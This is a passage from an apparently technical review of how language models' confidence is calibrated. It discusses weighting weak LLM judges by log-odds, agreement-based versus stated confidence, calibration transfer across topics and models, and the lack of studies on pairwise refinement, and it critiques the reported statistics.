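Accuracy and calibration both improved on average, but the evidence for better accuracy is stronger. In every row, ECE fell by less than accuracy rose, so higher accuracy alone could explain the better calibration. On the easiest set of problems, DeepSeek's ECE rose slightly. The paper doesn't report AUROC or Brier scores, which could help show whether the confidence became more informative.

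### Why weak judges can help

Several models can also judge the same answers. The usual advice is to keep the most accurate judges, but Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping nearly all of them if labelled examples are available. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because its verdicts can be reversed. If judges make independent errors, the best weight for a judge with accuracy *a* is

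$$w = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Weighting each judge by the natural log-odds of its accuracy gives a weight of 0.85 for an accuracy of 70%, −0.85 for 30% and 0 for 50%. Even a judge only slightly better than chance adds some information, and its disagreement with the others can show that a case is hard. In theory, adding a judge can never worsen the best achievable Brier score, but in practice researchers must estimate each weight from limited labels, and judges often make the same mistakes.

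Li tested this on four sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, the five most accurate judges together were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for all 38. But after calibration, the full panel had a lower log loss, 0.016 compared with 0.019 for the top five. Log loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct outcome, so lower is better.

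Those losses are suspiciously low. A wrong verdict assigns the correct outcome a probability of at most 50%, so its log loss is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.016 therefore means that the calibrated panel was wrong at most 2.3% of the time, down from 26% before calibration. A conversion that keeps the scores in order could achieve this only if nearly all the errors came from a misplaced cut-off, or if almost every pair had the same label. In the second case, the calibration would mostly reflect which label was more common. The argument for keeping weak judges is sound, but these results are weak evidence of how much those judges help.

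### Agreement across prompts and models

Kumar and colleagues also compared four sources of confidence when models answered whether one variable directly causes another. A direct link can be plausible but wrong. For example, exposure to a virus leads to a positive test, but only through infection. The models wrongly accepted 40% of such indirect links, compared with 28% of pairs that were neither indirect nor reversed links. About four-fifths of the wrongly accepted indirect links had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

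The table gives averages over six sets of variables for seven smaller models (4 to 14 billion parameters) and five larger ones (31 to 72 billion). This version of ECE squares the gap in each bin, so its values aren't comparable with the others in this report.

| Source of confidence | Smaller models, ECE | Smaller models, AUROC | Larger models, ECE | Larger models, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across models | 0.019 | 0.692 | 0.024 | 0.704 |
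| Agreement across five prompts | 0.038 | 0.661 | 0.016 | 0.772 |
| Token probability | 0.226 | 0.611 | 0.217 | 0.582 |
| Stated confidence | 0.229 | 0.358 | 0.205 | 0.448 |

Both kinds of agreement had much lower calibration error and ranked answers better. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the lowest corrected *p* was 0.1875. With six datasets and six pairs of methods, the test could not have produced a lower value, so the lack of significance is not evidence that the methods are equally good.

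A bigger concern is that some models that answered "no" may have stated the probability of "yes" instead of their confidence in their answer. The larger models were right 79.4% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.320. Even if every wrong answer had 100% confidence, those answers would add only 0.206 to the score, so the rest must come from right answers with low stated confidence. Stating the probability of "yes" would explain these low values and why AUROC was below 0.5. If the prompt had prevented this, the advantage of agreement over stated confidence could have been much smaller.

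### New topics, prompts and models

A conversion fitted to one set of questions can fail on another even if the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues combined several responses by averaging the confidence stated in those that gave the most common answer. After they trained the model on mathematics, these averages had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.097 on mathematics questions but 0.182 on general questions.

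One reason a conversion from scores to probabilities can be wrong on a new topic is that the model's overall accuracy changes. If right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores and only their proportions change, subtracting a constant from the log-odds of each probability corrects it. Suppose the conversion was fitted on questions the model gets right 60% of the time, and the model gets 30% of the new questions right. The difference in log-odds between 60% and 30% is 1.25, and subtracting it turns a probability of 80% into 53% and 60% into 30%. This correction requires only an estimate of accuracy on the new topic, which a small random sample can supply. But if the new topic also has more convincing wrong answers, the distribution of scores changes and the conversion needs refitting.

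Changing the prompt can have a larger effect. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares three ways of eliciting confidence from five Qwen2.5 models: a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a choice between answering and passing. Correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, so a method for converting the numbers into probabilities would be of little use for the phrases.

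Conversions from scores to probabilities don't carry over reliably between models either. Kumar and colleagues found that making token probabilities less extreme improved Gemma 4 31B's calibration but changed Qwen2.5 72B's much less. The best score to convert can also differ between models. In the isotonic results on TriviaQA, stated confidence did better than P(True) for gpt-oss-20b but worse for Qwen3-8B. A combined score needs a test on at least one model and one topic not used in the fitting, and new labels whenever the model changes.

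### The missing test of pairwise refinement

The most direct test of pairwise refinement would start with an open-domain question and a list of candidate answers that may include the right one. A model would score the candidates, compare them in pairs and revise the scores, without being told which answer is correct. Researchers would then check whether the revised scores predict correctness better than the original ones. As of early December 2026, we had searched for a published study that does this and found none.

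The closest studies each lack part of this method. *ART* (2026) uses Bradley-Terry comparisons to refine initial scores, but it scores arguments about whether a claim is true rather than answers to questions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,929 TriviaQA questions and wrong answers at three levels of plausibility, but the model judges each answer without comparing it with the others.

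Other studies, including the tournaments run by Guan and Du, compare rival solutions to the same problem and measure accuracy rather than calibration. In *V₁* (2026), pairwise checking raised accuracy on hard problems from 40.2% to 63.9%. But unlike short factual answers, those solutions contain steps that a judge can check. It is not yet known whether pairwise comparisons make confidence in factual answers more accurate.
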